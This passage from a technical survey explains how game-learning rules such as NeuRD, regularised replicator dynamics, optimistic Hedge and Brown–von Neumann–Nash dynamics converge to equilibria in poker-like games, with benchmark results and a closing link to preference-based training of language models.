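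The mistake is dividing by ρ_min. The local bound covers regrets that the gradient has already multiplied by ρ, and ρ can differ between positive and negative regrets. Suppose the regret for not calling alternates between +1 when ρ is 0.1 and −0.1 when ρ is 1. The weighted regrets cancel, so dividing their sum by ρ_min still gives zero. But the sum of the unweighted regrets, which CFR requires, grows by 0.9 every two rounds.

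The corrected paper adds a term of order T to the regret bound. Regret can never grow faster than that, so the theorem no longer guarantees convergence. A second theorem, about a variant that improves the value at each information state separately, needed the same correction because the opponent's reach probabilities distort the weights. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to repair the proofs using stronger properties of the local rule and its decreasing step sizes, but they found a counterexample in which regret alternates between positive and negative in a triangular wave of decreasing height. They do not know how often such sequences occur in practice.

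Liu and colleagues later proved the first convergence result for a policy gradient method in sequential games with hidden information. Their method also weights values by the player's own reach probability. It adds a regulariser and takes larger steps deeper in the game, so that early decisions change slowly while later ones adjust to them. They proved that the best strategy the learner passes through comes close to an equilibrium of the regularised game, but this guarantee does not cover the time average.

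### NeuRD at every information state

Hennes and colleagues avoid the problem in the 2018 proof by giving NeuRD the counterfactual regrets directly. Let β(s) be the total probability with which the opponent and the deal allow the game to reach s. With a table of logits, the update is

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + η·β(s)·[q(s, a) − v(s)],

where q(s, a) is the expected payoff after playing a at s, and v(s) is the average of q(s, a) under the current strategy. The product β(s)·[q(s, a) − v(s)] is exactly the counterfactual regret. Each logit therefore accumulates past counterfactual regrets, which makes the rule identical to CFR with Hedge as the local learner. The earlier link between policy gradient and CFR required a projection after every step, as *OpenSpiel* points out, whereas NeuRD works directly with softmax strategies.

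With a step of √(2 ln|A(s)|/T) at each information state, Hennes and colleagues bound the regret by

|S|·Δ·√(2T ln|A|),

however the opponent plays. Here |A| is the largest number of actions at any of the player's information states. (That step suits a small payoff range. When Δ is above about 8, the step should also be divided by Δ, because otherwise the bound can fail.) In Kuhn poker, each player has six information states with two actions, and payoffs run from −2 to 2, so the bound is about 28√T. After 10,000 rounds, the NashConv of the averaged strategies is at most 0.57, and a guarantee of 0.01 takes about 32 million rounds. The bound assumes the worst case at every information state at once, so actual play should converge much faster.

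### Poker with tables

Hennes and colleagues tested the tabular rule in Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. The deck has two suits of three ranks, each player has one private card, and a public card appears between two rounds of betting. The researchers ran NeuRD and softmax policy gradient with counterfactual values, updating the two players in turn and using the values of all actions at every state. They tried nine constant step sizes from 0.5 to 4 for each method. The methods differed only in the probability factor in the logit update.

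They then measured the NashConv of the reach-weighted averages. NeuRD's average approached the equilibrium faster and came closer to it. This is the paper's one test of time averages in a sequential game, and the two methods are well matched. It does not show whether policy gradient's average would never reach the equilibrium, as in biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, or would take much longer to reach it.

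### Poker with networks

Averaging strategies is easy when they are stored in a table, since the program only keeps a running total for every entry. Averaging a neural network's weights does not average its strategies. Liu and colleagues describe the two usual solutions. One stores many snapshots of the network and draws one for each game, which takes a lot of memory. The other trains a second network to imitate the average strategy, which adds errors.

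Neural Fictitious Self-Play, a 2016 method, takes the second route and trains the imitating network on a sample of its own past actions. Srinivasan and colleagues compared its averaged strategy with the current strategies of policy gradient learners in two-player Leduc poker. The policy gradient learners had an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping probability spread over several actions. The averaged network improved faster at first, but the policy gradient learners eventually reached a similar NashConv.

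Hennes and colleagues also replaced averaging in their network tests with entropy regularisation, which makes the current strategy itself move towards equilibrium. They applied it to both methods and tested them on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. Their five-card version of Goofspiel has hidden bids and 2,124 information states.

Each strategy was a network with two layers of 128 units, and each method ran from 40 random initialisations. A separate network, the critic, estimated the value of every action. After every 330,000 learning iterations, Hennes and colleagues multiplied all payoffs by −1 without resetting the networks, which gave three phases. Good actions became bad ones, so a learner had to return to actions it had almost stopped playing.

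NeuRD reached a low NashConv faster in all three games and finished lower, even though Hennes and colleagues chose the best regularisation strength for each method separately. Its average NashConv over the whole run was lower at every strength they tried and varied less with the strength. These results fit the explanation that the probability factor slows recovery, and they show that NeuRD's advantage carries over to neural networks. They provide no evidence about time-averaged strategies, because Hennes and colleagues measured only the current strategy.

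Apart from its use of a network, the network version also departs from the theorem in how it samples hands. It plays the current strategies, so it visits an information state s with probability ρ(s)·β(s). On average, each update is therefore the counterfactual regret multiplied by ρ(s), the same weight that invalidated the 2018 proof. Dividing each update by ρ(s) would remove the weight but produce very large updates at rarely reached states.

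### The price of sampling

Dropping the probability factor causes a similar problem with actions. The NeuRD update needs the payoff of every action, but a player in a real game sees only the result of the action it took. The standard correction is to divide that result by the action's probability. If an action with probability 0.01 returns −1, the estimate of its payoff is −100 when the player takes it and 0 otherwise. The estimate has the correct mean of −1, but its standard deviation is about 10.

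The softmax policy gradient contains a factor of x, the action's probability, which cancels the division by x. NeuRD has no such factor, so the division stays, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. They propose dividing by min(1, x + c) instead, where c is a number between 0 and 1, and call this capped implicit exploration. Setting c = 0 gives NeuRD, and c = 1 gives almost the same update as softmax policy gradient.

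The table shows one update with step size 0.1 in a two-action game, after the player takes the action that had probability 0.01 and gets a payoff of −1.

| Rule | Divides by | Change in that action's logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Softmax policy gradient** | 1, after cancellation | −0.099 | 0.0082 |
| **NeuRD (c = 0)** | 0.01 | −9.9 | 0.0000005 |
| **Capped, c = 0.1** | 0.11 | −0.9 | 0.0041 |
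| **Capped, c = 1** | 1 | −0.099 | 0.0091 |

After a single bad result, NeuRD would play the action again only about once in two million rounds. Hennes and colleagues limit such extremes by blocking any update that would push a logit outside a fixed range. Their critic also avoids the division because it estimates a value for every action, although its estimates for rarely played actions are based on little data.

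The cap reduces the noise but brings back some of the probability factor. On average, the capped rule moves an action's logit at a rate equal to its payoff times x/(x + c), where x is the action's probability, plus an amount common to all actions. When x is much smaller than c, this multiplier is roughly proportional to x, as in policy gradient, so the time-average guarantee no longer holds when c is constant.

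Morrill and colleagues deal with this by shrinking c in proportion to 1/√t. They assume that payoffs are never positive, so the larger denominator makes rare actions look better than they are and encourages the learner to try them. Their theorem covers a repeated choice among n actions in which the learner sees only its own payoff. With high probability, sampling adds regret of order √(nT), up to a logarithmic factor, to the underlying rule's regret on the estimated payoffs. Total regret therefore grows more slowly than T if the underlying rule's regret on those estimates does.

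Morrill and colleagues tested their rule on two single-player tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart, with 20 runs of 300,000 steps per setting. In the ball task, the rule was unreliable with c = 0 and nearly matched softmax policy gradient with c = 1. In the pole task, it did substantially worse than policy gradient, and its results varied widely at every setting. They had tuned the learning rate for policy gradient alone and reused it for their own rule, so the comparison favours policy gradient. Neither task has an adapting opponent, the setting where NeuRD should help most, and they leave that test for later work.

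### How NeuRD has fared since

NeuRD is now used mainly within Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2021. R-NaD runs the replicator dynamics on payoffs modified to make the current strategy converge, and periodically updates the modification. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used R-NaD to learn a board game with hidden pieces. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied OpenSpiel's version to Liar's Poker with several players, where R-NaD has no convergence guarantee, and *NashDreamer* (2026) uses a variant for simultaneous moves. All these systems rely on the current strategy, so they never use the time-average property that motivated NeuRD.

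R-NaD has compared unfavorably with better-developed policy gradient methods, and it failed to outperform them in the large benchmark by Rudolph and colleagues. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether NeuRD was the cause by replacing it with PPO and keeping the rest of R-NaD. PPO is a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the strategy.

The replacement sometimes made the results worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but in larger games it improved them substantially and closed much of the gap to NashPG, the paper's own method. NashPG also beat the original R-NaD head to head, by an average of 0.16 per game in Liar's Dice, 0.10 in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em and 0.11 in Battleship.

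Yu and colleagues conclude that NeuRD is the bottleneck in large games. Their experiment does not show that the probability factor helps, because PPO differs from NeuRD in several other ways. The payoffs also stayed fixed, so the experiment did not include the sudden reversals in which NeuRD had done well.

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, used a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose payoffs vary continuously, over windows of 1,250 or 2,500 iterations. The regularised replicator dynamics behind R-NaD swung widely around the moving equilibrium, while another rule from evolutionary game theory, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, stayed closer to it. They also argue against time averages in such games, because strategies learned under the old payoffs stay in the average after the equilibrium has moved.

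## Learning rules whose current strategy converges

A learner does not need to average its strategies over time if its current strategy converges to the equilibrium. Several rules converge this way with small changes to the replicator dynamics or Hedge, and they have largely replaced averaging in work with neural networks.

### What an average costs

Averaging takes a lot of memory for programs that play with neural networks. Perolat, Munos and colleagues point out in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) that Neural Fictitious Self-Play keeps two data sets, one 600 times the size of the game and the other 2,000 times.

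An average also lags when the payoffs change. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, tested this in Rock-Paper-Scissors with one win worth 6 and the other two worth 1. The large win was paper's over rock for the first 3,000 steps, rock's over scissors for the next 3,000, and scissors' over paper after that. At equilibrium, players choose the action outside the large matchup three quarters of the time, so the equilibrium jumps from (0.125, 0.125, 0.75) to (0.125, 0.75, 0.125) and then to (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). The NashConv of averaged replicator dynamics and averaged Hedge fell fast in the first phase but much more slowly after the first change, and the lag was even clearer after the second.

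Suppose the average strategy is at the old equilibrium when the payoffs change, and all later play averages out to the new one. When there have been n times as many steps since the change as before it, old play still makes up 1/(n + 1) of the average. At the end of the second phase that share is one half, the average is about (0.13, 0.44, 0.44), and an opponent who plays rock earns 2.19 per round against it. Cutting this gain to 0.044 would take about 300,000 steps with fixed payoffs. In the third phase, twice as many steps come before the change, so 3,000 new steps remove only a third of the error. Averaging only recent play would shorten the lag, but the window would have to cover several cycles of play.

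Cycling causes a further problem when payoffs drift. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually moved the large win from one matchup to another over 2.7 million steps. One learner used Cross Learning, a simple rule that follows the replicator dynamics when its steps are small. It was circling near an edge of the triangle when the drift began. As the equilibrium moved towards the centre, the loop widened and carried the learner towards the boundary, where it rarely tried some of its actions. By step 2.1 million, its NashConv was consistently above a third of its maximum, worse than random play. Two learners based on rules that converge to the equilibrium stayed close to it throughout.

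### Entropy regularisation turns circles into spirals

Perolat and colleagues stop the circling by changing the payoffs slightly. They subtract τ log(xₐ/μₐ) from the payoff of each action, where μ is a fixed reference strategy, such as equal thirds, and τ sets the strength. An action that the learner plays more often than the reference does loses a little, and an action that it plays less often gains. Each player also receives the opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum and cancels when we compare two actions. Under the replicator dynamics, each logit now moves at the rate

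θ̇ₐ = (Ax)ₐ − τ log(xₐ/μₐ) + (an amount common to all actions).

In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors with a uniform reference, the equilibrium stays at the centre by symmetry. Let δ be the vector of small deviations of the logits from zero, with a sum of zero. Then xₐ ≈ 1/3 + δₐ/3, and

δ̇ = (1/3)Aδ − τδ.

The first term rotates δ around a circle, completing one lap every 10.9 units of time. The second pulls δ straight towards zero, so its distance from zero shrinks like e^(−τt). Each lap reduces this distance to about a third of its previous value when τ = 0.1, and to 90% when τ = 0.01.

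The pull also overcomes the outward drift of Hedge if the step size η is small enough. Each update multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ητ)² + η²/3, which is below 1 when η < 2τ/(τ² + 1/3). For τ = 0.1, the strategies spiral inwards at any step size below 0.58.

Far from the centre, a relative of the constant K gives the proof. Let p′ be the equilibrium of the game with changed payoffs, and let D = Σ p′ₐ log(p′ₐ/xₐ), a measure of distance that is zero only at x = p′. The original payoffs cancel out of the rate of change of D, as they did for K. The penalty leaves

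Ḋ = −τ[D + Σ xₐ log(xₐ/p′ₐ)].

The second term in the bracket is never negative, so D falls at least as fast as e^(−τt) from any interior start. Perolat and colleagues prove the same exponential bound for sequential games with hidden information, if the penalty at each decision point is divided by the probability that the deal and the other players' choices lead there. Omitting this division is better suited to learning from sampled games, but the guaranteed rate then falls as the smallest of these probabilities falls.

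Regularisation shifts the equilibrium. In the biased game with ν = 3, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1 move it from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.224, 0.596, 0.180). For weak regularisation, the NashConv at the shifted point is about 0.9 times τ. Perolat and colleagues remove the shift in rounds. Once the learner has settled, its strategy becomes the new reference and learning continues. The table shows these rounds for the biased game with τ = 0.1.

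| | Strategy | NashConv |
|---|---|---|
| **First reference** | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.33 |
| **After round 1** | (0.224, 0.596, 0.180) | 0.087 |
| **After round 2** | (0.198, 0.604, 0.197) | 0.017 |
| **After round 3** | (0.200, 0.600, 0.200) | 0.003 |

They prove that the rounds converge to an equilibrium of the original game if all its equilibria are interior, and conjecture the same for other games. With a smaller τ, each round ends closer to the equilibrium but takes longer, because settling takes time of order 1/τ.

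In Leduc poker they trained networks with the NeuRD update and let τ decay from 1 to a fixed final value. The best final value, 0.05, gave the current strategy a NashConv of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for Neural Fictitious Self-Play and at least 0.2 for the other methods in OpenSpiel. With very small final values, learning sometimes diverged. When they replaced the reference every 75,000 steps, learning converged even with τ kept high, so the method depended less on the choice of τ. They also suggest that the current strategies of Srinivasan and colleagues converged in this game because of an entropy bonus of 0.1, which the 2018 theory had not included.

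DeepNash applied the same loop to Stratego, starting from a random reference. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, it learned where to place its pieces and how to move them, without search, and reached the level of human experts.

### Stepping on predicted payoffs

Other rules leave the payoffs alone and change the point at which the learner measures them. An extra-gradient rule takes a trial step, finds the payoffs there, and then goes back and takes the real step with those payoffs. For Hedge in self-play, this means

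x̂ₐ ∝ xₐ exp(ξ(Ax)ₐ),  then  xₐ(t+1) ∝ xₐ exp(η(Ax̂)ₐ).

Ordinary steps drift outwards because they follow the tangent, but the payoffs a little further along the circle push the learner slightly inwards. Near the centre of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, each step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ηξ/3)² + η²/3.

With η = ξ = 0.1, the distance halves about every 416 steps, the same time plain Hedge takes to double it. With a longer look-ahead of ξ = 1 and η still 0.1, the distance halves every 22 steps.

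Fasoulakis and colleagues analyse this version of Hedge with a large ξ and a small η. As ξ grows, the trial strategy approaches a best reply to the opponent's current one. They prove that NashConv shrinks geometrically, like cᵗ with c < 1, until play is close to equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique and η is small enough, NashConv keeps shrinking geometrically to zero. Because c depends on the game, convergence can be slow in some games. They also prove that the rule lacks the no-regret property, so it does not have Hedge's protection against an arbitrary opponent.

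Optimistic rules avoid the second measurement by predicting the next payoffs from the last two. Optimistic Hedge replaces the payoffs u(t) in Hedge with 2u(t) − u(t−1). Near the centre, the inward pull is the same as for the extra-gradient rule with ξ = η, up to terms of higher order in η. The prediction is accurate only if payoffs change smoothly from step to step, and Zhang and Stella note that these methods do worse when the payoffs are noisy.

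### Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics

George Brown and John von Neumann proposed another rule in 1950, and it needs neither a reference strategy nor a prediction. Let hₐ be the advantage of action a if it is positive, and zero otherwise, and let S be the sum of the h's. Then

ẋₐ = hₐ − S·xₐ.

The strategy moves towards the mixture h/S at rate S. If only one action beats the average, the strategy moves straight towards that action, as under the best-reply dynamics, but slows down as the action's advantage shrinks. At (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, only paper has a positive advantage, 0.4, so the probabilities change at the rates (−0.24, 0.32, −0.08). Under the replicator dynamics, the rates are (0, 0.08, −0.08).

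For self-play in a symmetric zero-sum game, a few lines show why the circling stops. The average payoff is zero, so hₐ is the positive part of (Ax)ₐ. Let Γ be half the sum of the squares of the h's. Its rate of change is

Γ̇ = h·Aẋ = h·Ah − S·(h·Ax) = −2SΓ.

The term h·Ah, which would keep the strategy cycling, is zero because any vector of weights has zero payoff against itself in such a game. Since S is at least M = √(2Γ), we have Ṁ ≤ −M², so M is at most 1/t. No action can earn more than M, so the NashConv of the current strategy is at most 2/t. This bound is of the same order as the one for the replicator's average, 2(ln n)/t, and it doesn't require an interior equilibrium.

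The rule is sensitive to noise, because taking the positive part of a noisy advantage overstates it on average. An action with no real advantage still receives some probability whenever its estimate is positive. With step sizes that shrink like t^(−2/3), Zhang and Stella prove that the expected value of Γ falls like t^(−2/3) to a floor proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Since Γ is a squared payoff, the possible gains fall like t^(−1/3).

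The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule can be used with a network by raising each logit at a rate of hₐ/xₐ, the positive part of the action's advantage divided by its probability. Policy gradient instead multiplies the advantage by the probability, and the replicator dynamics use the advantage unchanged, so the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule brings back neglected actions fastest. In tests with fixed payoffs, it improved faster at first than rules with a reference strategy, although those rules sometimes ended with a lower NashConv. In a version of Kuhn poker where the bet size changed from 1 to 2, then to −2 and then to 6, its NashConv stayed lower than that of R-NaD, which oscillated.

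### How fast the current strategy can converge

The best known rates depend on what the players observe. The table gives NashConv after t rounds, leaving out logarithms and most constants. Here d is the number of actions per player.

| What each player observes | Average strategy | Current strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **The payoffs of all actions** | 1/t with optimistic rules | Geometric, with constants that depend on the game; 1/√t in every game |
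| **Only its own payoff** | 1/√t | t^(−1/4), the best possible |
| **The payoff and the opponent's action** | 1/√t | √(d/t), the best possible |

For the first row, sources disagree about the rate that holds for the current strategy in every game. Fasoulakis and colleagues give 1/√t. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives 1/t and credits a 2018 paper. But *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2018 paper with 1/t for averages only, and cites a proof that some rules, including optimistic mirror descent, cannot reach 1/t with the current strategy unless the constants depend on the game. For such rules, 1/√t is therefore the safer figure.

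A learner that fixes its target accuracy ε in advance can do better. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, combines entropy regularisation with optimistic Hedge and sets the regularisation strength according to ε. The current strategy comes within ε of equilibrium after about 1/ε iterations. Earlier work had shown this for two players, and Ma shows it for multi-stage games where many players compete in pairs.

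When players see only their own payoffs, requiring the current strategy to converge slows learning. Fiegel and colleagues proved this in 2025 with a game that has two actions per player and an unknown number ε, which can be positive or negative. Player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on ε, while Player 2's is always an even split. Against an even split, both of Player 1's actions lose half a point on average, so Player 1 learns nothing about ε.

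Player 1 learns only when Player 2 deviates, and a deviation of size δ yields information of order (δε)² per round. Over T rounds, this must add up to about 1 before Player 1 can tell the two games apart. If Player 2 can keep making large deviations, an ε of order T^(−1/2) is detectable. If Player 2's current strategy must converge as well, δ has to shrink along with ε, the total is about Tε⁴, and only an ε of order T^(−1/4) is detectable. An average does not have this conflict, because Player 2 can keep deviating as long as the deviations cancel out. (The exponent 1/4 applies to the root-mean-square error. For the mean error it is 1/3, because players can then explore through rare but large deviations.)

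The first algorithm for this setting, from 2023, converged at a rate of t^(−1/8). In 2026 Fiegel and colleagues achieved t^(−1/4) at every round. They regularised with −Σ log xₐ, which penalises very small probabilities more heavily than entropy does, and reduced the regularisation strength at about the same rate.

A player who sees the opponent's actions can estimate each entry of the payoff matrix separately, so the conflict disappears. Zhang's *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (September 2026) proves a bound of order √(d/t), up to logarithms, that holds at every round t with high probability. An earlier algorithm had a bound of order d²/√t.

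Zhang's algorithm makes the current strategy converge by averaging. Two hidden learners update with a modified Hedge rule, and the players play a weighted average of the hidden strategies, mixed with the result of the previous phase. Each phase halves the guaranteed bound on NashConv. A program can play this average in a small game, but a neural network cannot easily do so.

The bound shows how the error scales, but its constants are very large. With three actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and an allowed failure probability of 0.1, the first phase alone takes more than 7 million rounds and only lowers the guaranteed NashConv from 2 to 1.

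### Policy gradient with strong regularisation

Researchers working on games with hidden information long assumed that ordinary policy gradient was unsuitable, and used methods based on averages or best replies. Rudolph and colleagues tested that assumption. They suspected that policy gradient had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had tuned it poorly, particularly by using too little entropy regularisation.

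Their starting point was magnetic mirror descent, a 2023 method that chooses each new strategy x to maximise

x·u − α·KL(x, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(x, x(t)),

where KL is the same kind of distance as D above, with the roles of its two arguments as written. The first term favours high payoffs. The second pulls the strategy towards a fixed strategy ρ, called the magnet, and with a uniform ρ it acts like an entropy bonus. The third keeps the step small. PPO and similar methods contain the same three elements in other forms.

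They wrote fast code to compute exact exploitability, half of NashConv, for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. One was Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The others were versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex on a three-by-three board in which players cannot see each other's moves. For each game they compared three policy gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG and magnetic mirror descent) with four others:

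- Neural Fictitious Self-Play;
- PSRO, which trains best replies to a mixture of earlier strategies;
- ESCHER, a neural form of counterfactual regret minimisation;
- R-NaD.

They tried 50 settings for each combination of method and game, running each setting three times for 10 million steps. They then reran the five best settings with ten new random seeds to guard against picking settings that had done well by luck. The experiments took 7,000 runs in total.

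The three policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. Neural Fictitious Self-Play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO occasionally solved one version of Hex but did poorly in most games, and in all four board games the median setting in the tuning runs had an exploitability of about 1, the maximum. Direct matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

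The strength of the entropy bonus made a large difference. The best average results came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Near the centre of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, softmax policy gradient with an entropy bonus of τ multiplies its distance from equilibrium by e^(−10.9τ) each lap, as does the regularised replicator. A coefficient of 0.01 therefore removes a tenth of the distance per lap, while 0.1 removes two thirds. The larger coefficient also allows larger steps. In the logit update, the path turns outwards at step sizes above about 0.18 when τ = 0.01 and above about 1.7 when τ = 0.1.

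This result is compatible with the failure of policy gradient's average in the biased game, where play loops without approaching the equilibrium. With an entropy bonus, play that starts near the regularised equilibrium spirals into it, so the extra probability factor affects only the speed of convergence. For ν = 3 and τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium has a NashConv of 0.087, less than half the 0.20 at which the unregularised average stalls when play starts from equal thirds. Rudolph and colleagues measured the current strategy throughout, so their benchmark gives no evidence about the averages of plain policy gradient.

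Regularised policy gradient is best justified for neural networks in large games. When a table of strategies fits in memory, methods that average strategies are far more precise. In hidden tic-tac-toe, a version of counterfactual regret minimisation reached an exploitability of 0.0004 after 512 passes through the game. Magnetic mirror descent with a network reached about 0.14 after 10 million steps, as estimated by training an opponent against it. This is not a comparison at equal effort, because the passes use the complete rules of the game while the network learns from sampled play.

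Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of the five games are alike, that each rival approach had only one representative, and that all methods were still improving when the runs stopped. Longer runs or very different settings might help the other methods more.

### Language models and cyclic preferences

The same choice arises when developers train a language model on human preferences. Most raters may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no single score can rank the three. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos and colleagues, treats the choice of answers as a symmetric zero-sum game. Each player offers an answer and wins if the rater prefers it. The equilibrium is a mixture of answers that no other model's answers would beat more than half the time. Averaging all the models from a training run would mean storing them, so their method regularises towards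 a reference model, and its current strategy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the reference at intervals, as in the rounds of Perolat and colleagues, to remove the remaining shift. The shift matters more here than in Rock-Paper-Scissors because preferences are often weak. If raters prefer each answer to the next only 60% of the time, the payoffs are a fifth of what they would be if all raters agreed, so the same regularisation has more effect on the result. Zhang names preference learning as a natural setting for the √(d/t) bound, because the learner sees both answers in every comparison.
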